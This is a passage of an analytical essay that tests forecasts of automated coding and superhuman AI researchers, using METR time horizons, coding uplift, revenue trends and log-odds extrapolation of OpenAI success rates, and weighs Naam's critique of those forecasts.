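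In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The table shows how each change affects a simple extrapolation from a four-hour horizon in April 2026.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | February 2031 | October 2029 |
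| One year | May 2030 | April 2029 |

Dividing the required horizon by three removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the faster rate and nine at the slower one. Shortening the doubling time by six weeks brings it forward by 13 to 16 months, about twice as much. The required horizon nevertheless attracts more argument, because it is plainly a guess.

Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is earlier than any in the table because his model assumes that doubling times shorten as AI speeds up research. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at four months, the one-year horizon arrives in May 2028 and the three-year horizon about two months later, so his change from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon hardly affects the date.

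Requiring a stricter success rate makes the date later. Going from 80% to 99% adds 4.5 doublings under Ord's half-life model and slightly more than five on a typical METR curve, a delay of 18 to 21 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, so the true delay could be much longer.

The forecaster then has to allow for the gap between test tasks and real work. If a model's horizon on real work is a tenth of its measured one, it lags by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* made a similar allowance in 2025 and found that, even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten, within a decade agents would complete a large fraction of software tasks lasting days or weeks. Adding a fixed delay works if the gap stays the same size, but the delay will be too short if the gap widens because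 horizons on real work double more slowly than horizons on tests.

The doubling time may change. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about METR's January revision, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, still tenfold a year.

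Faster growth has brought some of METR's dates closer. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. If the 50% horizon grows from the working week reported in November and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches two months of human work in August 2027. The 80% horizon reaches the same length between April and July 2028 if it stays between a fifth and an eighth of the 50% horizon. That is about when the September paper predicted such projects would be automated, though the calculation assumes that research projects resemble METR's software tasks.

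### Extrapolating how much AI helps

In April the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding. By August it listed "huge weaknesses" in the method. It was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how quickly the doubling time shrinks, which could lead to very different dates.

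The group's new preferred measure was *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group modelled uplift minus 1 as growing exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

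That date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the lower end of a METR study's results, as a rough minimum. With that value and his other estimates unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in April 2026. With that value and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would arrive in early 2027.

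The doubling time comes partly from the same staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so they aren't strictly comparable. The calculation also subtracts 1 from each uplift, which magnifies any error in the low starting value. If the true earlier uplift had been 1.5, the calculated doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two. The forecasters allowed for some of this by adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose a still longer doubling time out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

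A third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the group guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also rises when a company buys more chips to serve customers, even if its models cannot program unaided.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the uncertain inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, except for Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his own values. The combined model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead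 lowered to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out.

The group also checks how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*. In August it estimated that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The check benefits from using predictions published beforehand, but the result depends on which of them the graders count. The scenario was right about coding agents but wrong that China's government would have consolidated the country's AI projects by then.

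### Why the November forecast says 2027

METR's investigation at Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

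Horizon forecasts change considerably if progress speeds up. Anthropic's capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in Epoch's index. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's index, the doubling time has fallen from four months to about two. The nine doublings to a one-year horizon would then take 19 months instead of 36, moving the April 2029 date in the earlier table to November 2027.

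Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One method extrapolates *research taste*, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
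| Continue the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if the runs also have to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that makes recent growth less steep. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, March 2028, is later than most of these dates, though its definition doesn't require the system to replace anyone.

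The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on evidence from one company, Anthropic. The automation levels are Claude's ratings of Anthropic's work, much of the uplift evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, and the full model relies on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. If that pace is actually 1.3 times the old rate, which wouldn't surprise METR, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone speeds up the work by a factor of only about 1.24. Other developers may be moving at a different pace.

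Research taste is the hardest input to measure. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that one pre-training specialist agreed but wasn't at all confident that this would last. If taste improves more slowly than programming, coding could be fully automated well before research is.

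In a report quoted by thezvi, METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This supports the forecast, but METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its current view.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described what was happening. Lifland's median moved from around 2030 to 2027 because of that report, whose most informative evidence is mostly not public.

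### Turning OpenAI's success rates into dates

Someone who wants to date the automation of ordinary research tasks can skip the time horizon and extrapolate a success rate directly. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimated rate of success without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A straight line through those percentages would pass 100% in early 2028 and keep rising, which is impossible. Forecasters avoid this by using *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

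log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The success rate on the shorter tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. In log-odds, that is a rise from −1.21 to −0.16, or 0.15 a month. Over the same period, the success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, or 0.18 a month in log-odds. The table extends both trends at these monthly rates.

| Success rate | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
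| 80% | August 2027 | September 2027 |
| 95% | July 2028 | June 2028 |
| 99% | June 2029 | March 2029 |

The right-hand column gives a reason not to take these dates literally. If both trends continued, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones from about December 2027, which makes little sense if the tasks are otherwise similar. At least one of the trends has to change before then.

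Each trend is based on only two data points, and small errors in them can move the projected dates by more than a year. If the true rates for the shorter tasks were 26% and 43%, agents would reach 99% in mid-2030, but if they were 20% and 49%, agents would reach it in October 2028. The mix of delegated tasks may also have changed, as Infobae noted. If that change explains half of the rise in log-odds and has no further effect, agents would reach 80% in mid-2028 and 99% in early 2032.

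The AI grader also limits how high an agent can score. If it wrongly fails 5% of correct work, even a perfect agent will score only 95%, so OpenAI could not report 99% without a better grader.

The same method gives rough dates for monitoring the overnight training run. If the log-odds of success also rise by 0.15 a month from the reported 79%, agents will reach 97.7% in early 2028, which gives an even chance of a month without a failed night. They will reach the 99.65% needed for a 90% chance about a year later. The assumed rate comes from a mixture of other work, and no published trend for monitoring supports it.

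### Naam's case against the forecasts

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong about real work. In November 2026 he estimated the length of task that agents inside AI companies complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The lengths predicted from the models' capability scores were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times his estimates. *AI 2027* forecast that agents would by now complete tasks that take people months, which Naam puts at more than 100 times too long.

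Naam also argues that the gap is growing. If real work followed the same trend, forecasters could allow for even a 100-fold gap by adding two or three years to their dates, since it is only about seven doublings. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario predicts.

One reply is that the two sets of task lengths are based on different people. METR times skilled newcomers, while OpenAI's staff already know their own code and may be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but points out that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. If familiar staff are ten times as fast, a gap of about threefold remains at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. If they are only three times as fast, the remaining gaps are 11-fold and 14-fold. Familiarity could therefore explain most of the difference in task length, but not why one trend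 is slower than the other.

Changes in what researchers delegate might explain some of that. If they give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon can stay flat while the agents improve, though a shift towards monitoring has the opposite effect. Only repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model could show which effect is larger.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a good reason to expect better models soon, but weak evidence that agents can already complete long research tasks alone. Naam's critics can argue that research would hardly have doubled in pace if agents were useless on tasks longer than nine minutes. But agents can be very useful on tasks they often fail, as long as people can check the results quickly. Anthropic's staff said the speed-up came mainly from assistance, which is compatible with Naam's short horizons. METR also measured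 the doubling on well-specified tasks, which Naam thinks overstate what agents can do.

Other recent tests of real work support Naam's view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Newsroom America reported that models also fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, and that this didn't surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor.

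Naam's argument that growth is slow depends on using the 80% success rate, however. A METR-style curve through OpenAI's March rates reaches 80% at 13 minutes, and one through its two October rates reaches 80% at 16 minutes, which matches Naam's estimate although he calculated his differently. At that pace, the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months. But on the same curves, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, while the curves suggest little change on short ones. Both 80% figures are well below two hours, where the data for the curves begin, and tasks that no agent could complete would keep the 80% horizon low however good the agents became.

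The choice between these measures changes the forecast by years, even though both forecasts use the same four success rates. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, agents will reach 80% success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in 2033. Extending the trend in the log-odds of success on those tasks gives September 2027.
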